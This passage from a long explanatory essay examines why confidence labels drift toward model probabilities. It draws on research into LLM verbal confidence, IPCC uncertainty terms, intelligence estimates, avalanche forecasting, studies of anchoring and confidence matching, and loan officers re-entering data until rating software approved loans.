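A more detailed evaluation is not necessarily more accurate. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its own answer and either committed to it or replaced it with "I don't know". Kumaran then measured how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and committed answers from withdrawn ones. The measure is the probability that a random right (or committed) answer has higher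 confidence than a random wrong (or withdrawn) one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, this probability was on average 0.16 higher for commitment than for correctness.

This gap alone proves little, because perfectly calibrated confidence can produce one. Suppose a model states 60 percent confidence for half its answers and 90 percent for the rest, and is right exactly that often. It commits to the 90 percent answers and withdraws the others. Its confidence then separates committed from withdrawn answers with a perfect score of 1, but separates right from wrong answers with a score of only 0.70, because some answers given at 60 percent are right and some given at 90 percent are wrong.

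Kumaran recognises this and offers a better test. For four models that answered without written reasoning, he removed the part of the confidence ratings that could be predicted from the probability of the chosen answer. The remainder of the ten-class ratings still predicted commitment, with a median score of 0.64, but the median for correctness was 0.49. So part of the rating seems to reflect how likely the model is to stand by its answer, regardless of whether the answer is right.

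The evidence is weaker for the four models that reasoned before answering. Their stated confidence also predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, but the probability of the final answer is a poor measure of such a model's uncertainty. In four of the seven combinations where both were available, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than that probability did. Stated confidence therefore has some value, and for many commercial models it is the only signal users can get.

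A model's confidence can also change when its reasoning does not. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models gave the same partial reasoning higher confidence on average when the prompt contained additional context than when it contained only the problem. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) links confidence more closely to the phrasing of the reasoning than to its accuracy. In one model, expressions such as "wait" and "perhaps" were associated with higher confidence.

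### Copying the model's label into the record

Suppose a language model reads the flood file, answers that the river will flood and adds "high confidence". If the forecaster copies those words into the confidence field, the emergency manager will take them to mean that the gauges worked and the flood model had a good record on similar storms. They may only mean that the language model would keep its answer if offered the chance to withdraw it. Two failed gauges might lower its stated confidence, but none of the experiments on verbal confidence tested that. They used questions with known answers and supplied no evidence that could vary in quality.

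The forecaster could instead ask the model to rate the evidence and list which gauges had failed and which past storms were comparable. She could check that list, unlike a bare "high confidence". But if the model gives the probability and the rating in one reply, the probability may affect the rating. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) reports anchoring when models judged several attributes of the same text.

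A copied label may also affect later checks. If the agency sends the record to an LLM judge, the prompt will contain "high confidence" as though a reviewer had chosen it after looking at the evidence. In the compliance test, a wrong label in the prompt roughly halved the number of errors the judge corrected.

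## What do the records of real assessments show?

When labels match model numbers in an archive, the reason may be anchoring, shared evidence, or a written rule that tied the two together. In some archives, the two can't be compared because "confidence" was used to mean several different things.

### Counting terms in climate reports

In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood (2020) counted the uncertainty terms in three special reports that the IPCC published in 2018 and 2019. Each report opens with a summary for policymakers, which governments must approve. Such summaries averaged 4.3 uncertainty terms a page in the IPCC's fourth assessment, compared with 11.0 in the 2019 report on land and 10.8 in the 2019 report on the ocean and frozen regions.

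Confidence labels made up 79 percent of the uncertainty terms in the 2018 summary, on 1.5°C of warming, and 94 and 98.5 percent in the two 2019 summaries. Ratings of evidence and agreement, from which authors are supposed to derive the confidence level, had almost disappeared from the summaries, although authors still used them in the chapters. The 2018 summary had none, and they made up 1.5 and 0.5 percent of the terms in the 2019 summaries. Someone who reads only the summary therefore learns the confidence level but not the evidence behind it. An emergency manager would have the same problem if the flood forecaster wrote "low confidence" and did not mention the failed gauges.

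Low ratings were also rarer in the summaries than in the chapters. Authors told Janzwood that space was short and that governments wanted firm findings. One imagined governments asking, "if we have low confidence in this, why are you telling us about it?" This selection could mislead an auditor who read only the summaries, because she would seldom see a strong model result with a low label, even if the chapters contained many.

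She would have trouble matching labels to model outputs in any case. Authors often merged two findings from a chapter into one broader statement with a single label, so no single model output corresponded to that label. They also sometimes used "likely" in its everyday sense. One chapter of the land report predicts that large shifts in land use "will likely be necessary", apparently without a probability or a modelling study to support the word.

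An assessment can use more confidence labels without overstating its confidence. Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted the terms expressing certainty in the physical science volume of the IPCC's fifth assessment and found the tone "remarkably conservative". The count did not compare each label with the model output and evidence behind it, so it cannot show whether anchoring occurred.

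The choice of scale depends partly on who is writing. In the 2018 report, one chapter had 42 percent of the authors who had worked in the IPCC's physical science group and 71 percent of the likelihood terms. That is more than three times as many terms per physical scientist as in the other chapters, so the chapter's subject presumably mattered too. Mach and colleagues, who studied the fourth and fifth assessments in 2017, concluded that author teams had taken "a spectrum of approaches" to the relation between confidence and likelihood, and had often dealt with overlap between the two "differently and not transparently". These findings show that teams used the scales inconsistently, which makes anchoring harder to detect but is not itself a sign of it.

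### How authors chose between the scales

Janzwood also interviewed 14 people who had written parts of the two 2019 reports or had trained and supported the authors. Most followed the non-substitutional reading, using the likelihood term for a model's or study's result and the confidence label for their own judgement of that result. But one author said that "very confident" and "very likely" "represent similar levels of trust" in a finding. In an archive, this author's labels would match the numbers and look like anchoring, even though the match would come from how the author understood the scales.

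Most interviewees also treated the grid of evidence and agreement as a formula, so that "limited evidence, high agreement" became "medium confidence", although Mastrandrea and colleagues had supplied no formula with the grid. An author who follows this rule still bases the label on the evidence rather than the model's probability, roughly as intended. Two interviewees thought that giving a confidence level meant the authors took personal responsibility for the assessment, whereas ratings of evidence and agreement only described the literature.

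Authors mainly blamed lack of time for the uneven use of the uncertainty terms. Most of them do IPCC work on evenings and weekends, on top of their ordinary jobs, and special reports have shorter schedules than the main assessments. Some teams added the terms after writing their sections, once they knew which findings would go into the chapter's summary. Oversight was also weak. One interviewee wanted someone from outside the chapter team to do some "policing" during the final revisions, and participants rarely discussed particular terms at the meetings where governments approve the summaries.

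An author who adds the label last has already seen the model's range, and if she is in a hurry she may well take the label from it. The interviews do not establish that anyone did this. Janzwood also interviewed few of the people who handle model probabilities most often, since only two of the 14 interviewees had worked on a physical science report.

### Moving away from the model's range

Climate authors sometimes choose a label that departs from the model's number. IPCC authors called the 90 percent range for greenhouse warming between 1951 and 2010 "likely" instead of "very likely" because of uncertainties that the range did not include.

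Such a downgrade is good evidence of independent judgement only if authors apply it to some ranges but not others. If they lowered every "very likely" range by one step out of habit, anybody could predict the published term from the model output. An auditor would check whether downgrades were more common where the models were less well tested.

One team on the 2019 ocean report avoided likelihood terms for its glacier projections and wrote "medium confidence" instead, because the models for the next 100 years were fairly simple, although the team had consistent data that it could analyse quantitatively. The author who described this to Janzwood admitted that the team had not done it consistently, and that nobody was sure whether it always should.

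The glacier authors were following the panel's rule that a finding should have a likelihood only where confidence is high. This rule produces a pattern that an auditor could mistake for anchoring. Suppose a team has 100 model probabilities, 60 from models in which it has high confidence and 40 from models in which it has medium confidence. Under the rule, it publishes 60 findings with a likelihood term and 40 with only "medium confidence". Every published likelihood then comes with high confidence. The auditor might conclude that the numbers had made the team confident, although the team had published numbers only where it was already confident.

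For the fourth assessment, the IPCC attached odds to its confidence levels, so that "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. Authors who matched the label to a probability in that report were following their instructions. The 2010 guidance tells authors not to interpret confidence as a probability, so an auditor would have to separate the findings published under it from those published under the earlier rule.

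The panel's workshop document of February 2026 still relies on the 2010 guidance for the seventh assessment, but nobody can audit that assessment's findings until they are published. The IPCC (2026) invited experts to review a first draft of its physical science volume between 10 August and 2 October. Even after publication, the findings' labels may be hard to trace. According to the preprint *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, authors who apply the guidance often base confidence statements on expert judgement, without a transparent process that others could repeat.

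### Confidence in place of probability

Older American intelligence estimates contain too few numbers to test for anchoring. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, surveyed 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates from 1964 to 1994. Only 16 (4 percent) expressed any probability in numbers, even counting phrases such as "close to even". In one, from 1994, analysts gave a 70 percent chance that an election in South Africa would be held on schedule. That figure appears to be the analysts' own judgement, with no model output for a confidence label to follow.

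Friedman and Zeckhauser also examined a 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. Its introductory pages explained that likelihood and confidence were different. But in the key judgements, analysts used "confidence" 19 times to convey how probable a statement was, and never gave both a probability and a confidence level for the same prediction. They seem to have used "confidence" for whether past events had happened, such as a halt to the weapons programme in 2003, and likelihood terms for the future.

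This left readers guessing. When the analysts had "moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme, a reader could not tell whether the chance that it had was nearer 20 or 60 percent. Likelihood terms without a confidence level were no clearer. The analysts thought Iran "unlikely" to be able to enrich enough uranium for a weapon by 2013. As Friedman and Zeckhauser point out, this could have meant a 10 percent chance or a 40 percent chance, and in either case the analysts might have had low or high confidence in the figure. (The bands that ODNI set in 2015 would narrow this a little, because 10 percent now counts as "very unlikely".)

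At least one group of analysts had a table that treated confidence as probability. In 1984, after a contentious estimate on Soviet chemical weapons, an intelligence committee drew up a "Confidence Level Table" that matched expressions of likelihood to ranges of probability, according to National Intelligence University. If analysts followed the table, their labels would have agreed with the numbers because of a written rule, not because of anchoring.

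More recently, analysts seem to have chosen "moderate" confidence by default in most of their products. If so, that is evidence against the idea that their labels follow the probability of each event. But a label that is nearly always "moderate" is about as uninformative as one copied from the probability. Researchers at National Intelligence University give no figures for this habit, but they report that the 2015 requirement to state likelihood and confidence separately did not end the confusion, and that agencies were still issuing new or revised instructions in December 2018.

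### Near certainty with low confidence

National Intelligence University's example of a nonsensical judgement was saying with low confidence that an invasion will "almost certainly" happen. A real briefing came close to this combination. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) recounts it from the memoir of Michael Hayden, who directed the CIA. In 2007 Hayden briefed President George W. Bush about a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. His analysts were virtually certain that the site was military, and Hayden had no doubt that it belonged to a weapons programme. But they had found no plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel and no sign of work on a weapon, so he reported the programme with "low confidence". Bush replied that his policy allowed a pre-emptive strike only against an imminent threat and that the low confidence made a strike very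 difficult to justify, and he decided against one.

The near certainty seems to have come from what Hayden and his analysts already believed about Syria, while the label reflected the evidence they had found. The two statements were therefore compatible, and the label changed the decision. Hayden published his account nine years after the briefing, and one remembered case does not show how often analysts separate their prior beliefs from the evidence they have found.

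Analysts who don't separate probability from confidence may let their doubts about the evidence change the probability they give. In spring 2011, analysts and officials estimated the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their figures ran from 30 or 40 percent up to 95 percent, and the president said he found the discussion confusing. The case prompted Friedman and Zeckhauser to examine how analysts express uncertainty in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2013). Two analysts who interpreted the evidence identically could have given very different figures if one lowered her percentage because the evidence was thin and the other kept hers but called her confidence low. The figures don't show how much of the spread arose this way, but they do show that the group had not all anchored on one number.

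In the 2017 paper, Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and responsiveness to new information. They call evidence reliable when a judgement depends more on facts about the case than on prior assumptions. All three change for the flood forecaster when two gauges fail. Her estimate depends more on assumptions, her colleagues could reasonably hold a wider range of views, and a reading taken by hand could change her mind.

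Two survey experiments tested a division of confidence into three parts. In the first, national security professionals recruited through the National War College evaluated high-stakes decisions, and each part separately affected their evaluations. In the second, inexperienced people recruited online made political forecasts and could consistently tell the three parts apart. The results suggest that people can distinguish probability from confidence when someone explains the difference. They don't show that analysts do so in ordinary reports, where a single word covers all three parts, and the experiments did not test whether a model's number affects the choice of that word.

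### Avalanche forecasters and their models

Every day in winter, Swiss avalanche forecasters issue a verbal danger level, from 1 (low) to 5 (very high), with a model's prediction available to them. The level reflects both how probable avalanches are and how large they may be. It describes the danger rather than the quality of the evidence, so it is closer to a likelihood term than to a confidence label. A forecaster who lets a good model influence the level is not necessarily making a mistake.

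The institute that produces the forecasts began using a machine-learning model for danger levels in the winter of 2021–22. Ottmer (2022), writing for the institute, called it a "second opinion". According to PreventionWeb, three forecasters first assess the danger independently, then combine their assessments at a 3 p.m. briefing. They look at the model's danger levels only after that. The model's levels often match their own, and when they differ, the forecasters sometimes revise theirs.

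One would expect the model's danger levels to match the forecasters' often, even if no forecaster had looked at the model. *Assessing the performance and explainability of an avalanche danger forecast model* (Pérez-Guillén, Techel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two agreed about 70 percent of the time in live tests in 2020–21, the winter before the model became part of routine forecasting. Copying probably explains little of that agreement. The model and the forecasters used some of the same weather and snow data, and the developers had trained the model on danger levels from past forecasts. It could therefore learn the forecasters' habits as well as the behaviour of the snow.

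For comparison, *On using local avalanche danger level estimates for regional forecast verification* (Techel and Schweizer, 2017) analysed 9,553 danger ratings that trained local observers reported over nine winters, all before the model existed.

| Comparison | Same danger level |
|---|---|
| Two observers less than about 10 km apart | 78% |
| Local observers and the regional forecast | 76% |
| Model and forecasters, winter 2020–21 | about 70% |
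| Expected by chance | 38% |

The chance figure is the agreement expected from two unrelated sources that each use the danger levels as often as the regional forecasts did in those nine winters. The forecasts gave levels 1 to 4 in 14, 44, 41 and 1 percent of cases, and 0.14² + 0.44² + 0.41² + 0.01² is about 0.38. Agreement of 70 percent is far above that but below the rate at which neighbouring observers agreed. An auditor who found 70 percent agreement in an archive would have little reason to suspect copying. Agreement of 95 percent would justify a closer look, although a much better model could also produce it.

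Even the 76 percent agreement may include some human influence. Observers filed their ratings between 11 a.m. and 10 p.m., after the morning forecast had come out, and they were instructed to use all available information, including what they had learned from other people. Forecasters then used the observers' ratings to prepare the next forecast. Techel and Schweizer put the agreement lower, at 71 percent, after allowing for the observers' uncertainty and biases.

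Agreement also doesn't show which forecasts were right. *Can model-based avalanche forecasts match the discriminatory skill of human danger-level forecasts?* (Techel, Purves and colleagues, 2025) compared the official forecasts and three models with 2,977 natural and 1,223 human-triggered avalanches reported over three winters. A good forecast should give a higher danger for the places and days of those avalanches than for the Swiss Alps in general. The models and the official forecasts did this about equally well, though the official forecasts had a small but statistically significant advantage. The forecasters had access to the models' predictions while they worked, so the official forecasts were not independent of the models.

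It may seem that forecasters who do better than a model cannot be relying on it too much, but they can. In the river-level example, where the forecaster's error variance was 16, the model's was 4 and their errors were unrelated, the best weight of 0.8 on the model gave a combined error variance of 3.2. If she gives the model a weight of 0.95 instead, the variance is

0.95² × 4 + 0.05² × 16 = 3.65.

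A forecaster who relies too much on a model can still do better than the model alone, but not as well as she could. A small advantage over the models could therefore mean that forecasters rely on them too much, or that they use them well and have only a little to add.

The Swiss study shows that the model and the forecasters share much of their evidence, but it cannot show whether the forecasters anchor on the model. Techel and colleagues did not set out to measure that and compared only the published forecasts. The three assessments made before the briefing would be more useful because they are first judgements. If the institute has kept them, an analyst could estimate how much weight the forecasters give the model when they revise.

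Those early assessments will become more necessary if developers retrain the model on danger levels that forecasters set after seeing its output. The model and the forecasters could then agree more every winter without either getting better at predicting avalanches.

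## Why does the label move toward the number?

A forecaster may write "high confidence" beside a model's 0.82 because the number has affected her thinking, or because the agency's form or rules make that label the easiest one to file. A remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. For example, hiding the number until she has chosen a label won't help if the agency's software then replaces her label with a word that matches the number. Psychologists have tested several of the mental causes, mostly with numerical estimates. Most of the procedural causes are inferred from how people fill in records.

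### Starting from the number

The oldest explanation of anchoring is *insufficient adjustment*. A person starts at the number she has seen and moves away from it until she reaches a value that seems plausible. Because plausible values form a range, she stops at the edge nearest her starting point.

Suppose the gauge readings would support either "low" or "medium" confidence. A forecaster who has seen the model's output of 0.82 might start from "high", come down one step and stop at "medium". If she had seen 0.05, she might have started from "low" and stayed there. The readings are the same in both cases, so the difference between the labels would come from the model's number.

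In the insufficient adjustment model, people adjust their estimates in only one direction, away from the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that they do. This result counts against the proposed adjustment process but doesn't explain why anchors affect estimates.

The psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed that an anchor affects which facts people remember, an effect they called *selective accessibility*. Someone asked whether a quantity is above or below an anchor first considers whether it might equal the anchor. She looks for facts that fit, and those facts then come to mind more easily when she makes her own estimate. A forecaster who reads 0.82 might think of the saturated ground and a similar week that ended in a flood, and forget the two failed gauges. The evidence would then seem more consistent than it is, and she would choose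 a higher confidence label. This explains fairly directly how a number could affect a rating of evidence. According to another account, numeric priming, large numbers bring other large numbers to mind, but this does little to explain the choice of a word.

If selective recall causes anchoring, forecasters who see a higher number should list more evidence for a flood and less against it. The effect should also shrink when the anchor brings to mind only what people would have thought of anyway. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, report that anchoring disappeared under such conditions. Earlier support came from three studies in *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect* and four in *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (1999). In the first three, an anchor's strength depended on whether the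 information it brought to mind applied to the later question. *Anchoring Revisited* describes the theory as the accepted explanation.

The selective accessibility theory has since lost much of that support. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, the psychologists Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) tried to repeat a finding from *The use of category and exemplar knowledge* that they considered a key sign of selective recall. Four experiments did not reproduce it, and a fifth with a different method found no sign of selective recall either. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, people compared something with an anchor and then named an example from the same category. The anchor did not bring matching examples to mind. Selective recall may still affect someone who reads a long flood file, but it is a weak basis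 for choosing a remedy.

Both accounts also have trouble explaining why a number would move a label. In some experiments, anchoring disappeared when the anchor and the answer were in different units, and a probability differs more from a verbal rating of evidence than metres do from feet.

### Answering an easier question

To fill in the label, the forecaster has to judge how well supported the 0.82 is, which means checking the evidence. "How probable is a flood?" is a much easier question, because the answer is already on the screen. She may answer the easier question and believe she has answered the harder one. The difference in scales doesn't prevent this, because she only has to turn a strong-looking probability into a strong-looking word.

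If this is what happens, the label should follow whatever probability she ends up with, including one she worked out herself. Hiding the model's output would not make the label independent, because she would base the label on her own figure. Her label should also be "low" when the probability is 0.05. If she writes "high" at both 0.05 and 0.95, she is probably reporting how sure she is about what will happen. The Dutch general practitioners may have done the same, since their confidence rose toward both ends of the probability scale.

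The case for this mechanism rests on argument. The argument is attractive because the two questions sound alike and analysts and climate authors have often used "confidence" to mean probability.

### Matching a confident partner

People who work in pairs come to report similar levels of confidence, which psychologists call *confidence matching*. One partner may become surer, or may only change what she reports. In *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching* (2025), Friedemann, Bang and Yeung tried to distinguish these possibilities in experiments with 29 and 59 people.

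Participants judged, for example, which of two boxes held more dots, and rated their confidence from 50 to 100 percent. On two thirds of the trials, they then saw a partner's answer and confidence. A computer generated the partners, but participants believed they were people who had taken part earlier. One partner's confidence averaged about 67 percent and the other's about 92 percent, although both were right 80 percent of the time. On the remaining trials, participants could take a second, easier look before settling on an answer. The only drawback was the extra time, so declining suggested that they were privately sure.

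In one version of the task, participants got no feedback and earned more for accurate confidence ratings. In the other, they got feedback on every trial, and whichever partner reported higher confidence decided the pair's answer, so a participant who gave modest ratings when paired with a confident partner would almost never decide the answer.

Participants reported more confidence with the confident partner, by 4.5 and 5.7 percentage points in the two experiments without feedback and by 7.4 and 7.5 points with joint decisions. For comparison, they were only about 5 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

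The second looks suggest that the two versions worked differently. Without feedback, participants tended to take a second look more often with the hesitant partner, as though they felt less sure, but this tendency was not significant in either experiment. The difference between the two versions was significant in the first experiment and just short of significance in the second. Comparing trials with the same stated confidence gave a more consistent result. When pairs decided jointly, participants were more likely to ask for a second look with the confident partner than with the hesitant one, apparently because their ratings had risen above their private confidence. Without feedback, this difference did not appear.

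A flood agency could apply the same idea by checking whether a forecaster who files "high confidence" still asks somebody to read the water level by hand. If she does, the model's number may have changed her report more than her opinion. If she has stopped asking, her opinion has probably changed too, and the town loses the manual reading as well as an honest label.

Matching changed how confident participants were, but their ratings separated right from wrong answers equally well with either partner. On a scale with only three labels, a similar shift can lose information. If a forecaster's "low" cases rise to "medium" and her "medium" cases rise to "high", her labels no longer separate the cases that used to be "medium" from those that were already "high".

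Matching also occurs in ordinary conversation. In *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026) had 105 pairs of students answer general knowledge questions. Partners' confidence became more alike on individual questions, whether they talked or only saw each other's ratings. Answers were most accurate overall when partners talked, but matching did not explain the improvement, since it predicted better accuracy only when partners saw ratings without talking. The paper also cites earlier work in which the less confident partner usually changed their confidence more. If forecasters treat a model like a partner, a model that reports high confidence would raise their labels more than one that reports low confidence would lower them.

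Matching can be useful. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* points out that the same expression of confidence can mean different things to different people, and partners who adapt to each other may come to mean the same thing by it. Matching works best when partners are about equally skilled. Otherwise the less able partner may sound as sure as the more able one.

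Li and colleagues attribute the drift in their income-prediction experiment to this kind of imitation, drawing on a theory that people apply social habits to computers without noticing. If this explanation is right, a forecaster's labels should drift over a season and stay high on days when the model is out of service. The evidence from pairs supports the claim that people match a confidence rating they see, but it doesn't show that they match a rating they know comes from a machine. A flood probability is also not a confidence rating, since a model that gives 0.05 may be as sure of a dry week as one that gives 0.95 is of a flood.

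### Taking the number as advice

A forecaster may move the label toward the model's number because they think the number is informative. *Anchoring Revisited* describes a conversational version of this explanation, in which people assume the experimenter is being cooperative and take the number as a hint that the answer is nearby. Forecasters in a flood agency have good reason to expect the number to be informative, since agencies buy models for the information they provide.

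Reviewers who treat the model's output as advice should give it more weight when the model has a good record and less when they learn that its gauges have failed. They should ignore a number from a wheel of fortune. Such a number did influence Tversky and Kahneman's participants, so treating numbers as advice cannot explain all anchoring. But it may well explain most of the movement of labels in a real office, where numbers are seldom random.

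A forecaster who treats the model's number as advice can have good reason to change her probability, say from 0.6 to 0.75, without also having reason to change her confidence label. If an output of 0.82 raises her label by the same amount whether or not the gauges are working, she is relying on the model for something its output does not measure.

### Sixty patients and a wrong classification

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians recruited online would stop relying too much on a model when experience contradicted it. In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the classification, decided whether to give the drug and learned at once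 whether the patient had recovered.

The classification was meaningless. In both groups, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues counted 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, as correct. In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

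| Experiment and AI classification | Patients treated | Mean effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, high sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First, low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second, high sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second, low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians followed the classification when they chose whom to treat, and after 60 patients they still believed the drug worked better for the "high sensitivity" group.

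The physicians' choices affected the evidence they saw. In the first experiment, a physician who treated 89 percent of one group and 56 percent of the other would see about 65 percent of the first group recover and 48 percent of the second. Her own decisions caused the entire difference, but it looked like confirmation of the AI's classification. In the second experiment, both groups recovered equally often, but a typical physician would see about 16 treated patients recover in the "high sensitivity" group and 8 in the other. That would mislead anyone who counted successes and forgot the untreated patients. Physicians who gave the drug to more "low sensitivity" patients also rated it as more effective for them. The correlations, 0.40 and 0.57 in the two experiments, fit this explanation but don't prove it.

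Physicians may also have answered an easier question than the one asked, reporting how often treated patients got better instead of how much the drug helped. The ratings for the "high sensitivity" group were 69.5 and 67.6, both close to the 70 percent of treated patients who recovered. The match may be a coincidence, and it does not explain the lower ratings for the other group.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the AI might have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and clinicians learn to respect established classifications. How reasonable depends on what a physician took "high" and "low" sensitivity to mean. Suppose she thought that, if the AI was right, 80 percent of treated patients would recover in one group and 40 percent in the other. In the first experiment she would typically treat 27 patients in the first group and see 19 recover,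 and treat 17 in the second and see 12 recover. Compared with a recovery rate of 70 percent in both groups, the evidence against the classification is

(0.7/0.8)¹⁹ × (0.3/0.2)⁸ × (0.7/0.4)¹² × (0.3/0.6)⁵ ≈ 52 to 1.

Even if she had started 90 percent sure of the AI, she should have finished about 15 percent sure. But if she expected recovery rates of 80 and 60 percent, the same patients would be evidence against the classification by only about 3 to 1, and she could reasonably remain 75 percent sure. The average ratings differed by 18.5 points, so the physicians may have believed the difference was only about 20 points. The first experiment is therefore weaker evidence of a failure to learn than it seems. The second result is harder to justify, since physicians gave ratings of 47 and 68 to a useless drug after seeing many untreated patients recover.

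In the first experiment, physicians who called the AI more reliable did not follow its classification significantly more than the others when they chose whom to treat. This counts somewhat against the advice account, although physicians gave their opinion of the AI only after the task. The experiment also had no group that worked without the classification and no group that received it from a human source. An earlier study by the same researchers had a similar result when members of the public saw a classification that nobody attributed to AI, so the result may not depend on the classification coming from AI.

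The experiments measured treatment choices and ratings of a drug, not confidence labels. For the flood agency, they suggest that a model can keep influencing people even when outcomes contradict it, especially if those who trust the model stop collecting the evidence that would show its faults. A forecaster who writes "high confidence" whenever she sees 0.82 won't send anyone to check the gauges, so she won't find out how often they were broken. If the river floods, her probability looks good, but she still won't know whether the evidence justified a "high". Feedback did reduce the drift in Li and colleagues' experiment, where participants learned directly whether each answer was right. Vinas and colleagues' physicians had to compare recovery rates across two groups, with and without treatment, which made the feedback harder to learn from.

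### Rules, forms and deadlines

An agency's confidence labels can match a model's numbers even if its forecasters think independently. The simplest way is a rule that converts numbers into words, such as "write 'high confidence' above 0.8". Some institutions have had such rules. The IPCC, for example, once attached odds to its confidence levels. If "high" is rare beside 0.79 and usual beside 0.81 in an agency's records, somebody is probably applying a cut-off, because the evidence is unlikely to improve so much between those two figures. A psychological pull toward the number would more likely make "high" gradually more common as the number rises.

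Forms can have a similar effect without any rule. When a form displays 0.82 directly above the confidence field, the forecaster may record how high that number is instead of judging how confident she is. If the field is already filled in with "high", she can accept that label by leaving it unchanged. Suppose 40 percent of forecasters leave the field as they find it, and half of the rest would choose "high" for a certain file. The share of "high" labels is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70 percent, if the field is prefilled with "high", and 30 percent if it is prefilled with "low". An agency can detect the form's effect by changing the form while keeping the evidence and the model's output the same.

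A rule that forecasters must justify disagreeing with the model is harder to spot as a cause because it looks like good management. Suppose the model's number corresponds to "high". If filing "medium" requires a paragraph of reasons and a supervisor's signature while "high" requires neither, a forecaster with ten files left will save her objections for the worst cases, and small disagreements will go unrecorded. Supervisors also see reasons only when somebody disagrees with the model, so they rarely discover an unjustified agreement. A gap between the labels forecasters file and those they would give privately is a sign of this effect. In Friedemann and colleagues' experiments, stated confidence seemed to differ from private confidence only in the version that rewarded people for adjusting what they reported. Those participants didn't have to write justifications, so the link to this kind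 of rule is an inference.

Time pressure probably strengthens the other mechanisms more than it acts as a separate one, because it leaves less time to adjust, look up the gauges or write a justification. The argument that it affects labels is that checking evidence takes longer than reading a number, so a forecaster in a hurry will skip the check. The pathologists gave the AI's figure more weight under a countdown, but they may have had good reason to, so a closer match near a deadline does not show which mechanism is responsible.

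Labels can also stay in a record after the evidence for them has changed, because people copy them from one version to the next. Suppose the forecaster correctly writes "high confidence" in the morning, two gauges fail at noon, and a colleague updates the rainfall figures but keeps the label. If each later reviewer has a 25 percent chance of reconsidering it, the label has a 0.75⁴, or 32 percent, chance of remaining after four updates. By then it may look as though five people agreed. If people copy labels this way, the labels should match the previous version better than the current evidence, and they should lag when the model's number changes. Copying therefore preserves an existing match between label and number but doesn't create a new one. The argument is stronger when the next reviewer is a language model, since GPT-4.1 corrected fewer errors in the compliance test when the prompt included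 a wrong label.

### When the label comes first

Sometimes people adjust the number to match the label. A forecaster who has already told the mayor that she has high confidence in a flood may rerun the model with different estimates for the missing gauges until the output looks strong enough. The record will then show a label that agrees with the number, although the number never influenced her confidence.

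*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) provides detailed evidence of this kind of behaviour at a large European bank, based on 242,011 applications for consumer loans from 2008 to 2010. Loan officers entered facts such as income and debts, and software computed a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and rejected any application that missed a cut-off. Officers could not overrule the software, but they could change the inputs and request another rating. Their bonuses depended on the loans they made, not on whether customers repaid them. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, but one risk-management system stored every attempt, generally without the officers' knowledge.

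In one case, an officer entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900 for a customer who wanted to borrow €4,000. The rating was 12, one step short of the cut-off at 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then raised the debts to €19,000, saw the application fail again, changed them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

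Officers made more attempts when an application's first rating was just past the bank's cut-off. Until the end of 2008 the cut-off was 14, and officers made 2.09 attempts on average when the first rating was 14 but 3.23 when it was 15. After the bank tightened the cut-off to 11, the jump came between 11 and 12 instead, from 1.93 attempts to 2.76.

Honest corrections, which some officers may have been making, should make ratings more accurate. But while the first rating predicted default, the later change in the rating added no useful information. Among loans that only just passed under the old cut-off, 12.2 percent of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.1 percent of those with two or fewer. Under the new cut-off, the figures were 10.1 and 7.8 percent. For loans with better ratings, the number of attempts made no significant difference.

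The published version of *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) reports that manipulation was widespread and that low-performing officers did more of it toward the end of the year. Pay seems to be an important cause. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied a corporate experiment that moved loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on loan volume. Officers made 31 percent more loans, and default rates rose by 28 percent.

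Loan officers wanted approvals rather than confidence labels, and few forecasters earn a bonus for using strong language. But a forecaster can produce the same result without entering anything false. Suppose there are several defensible ways to fill in data for the missing gauges, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of giving an output above 0.8. If she tries four and keeps the highest output, the chance that it exceeds 0.8 is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. The saved record shows only that run, and its figure seems to support her.

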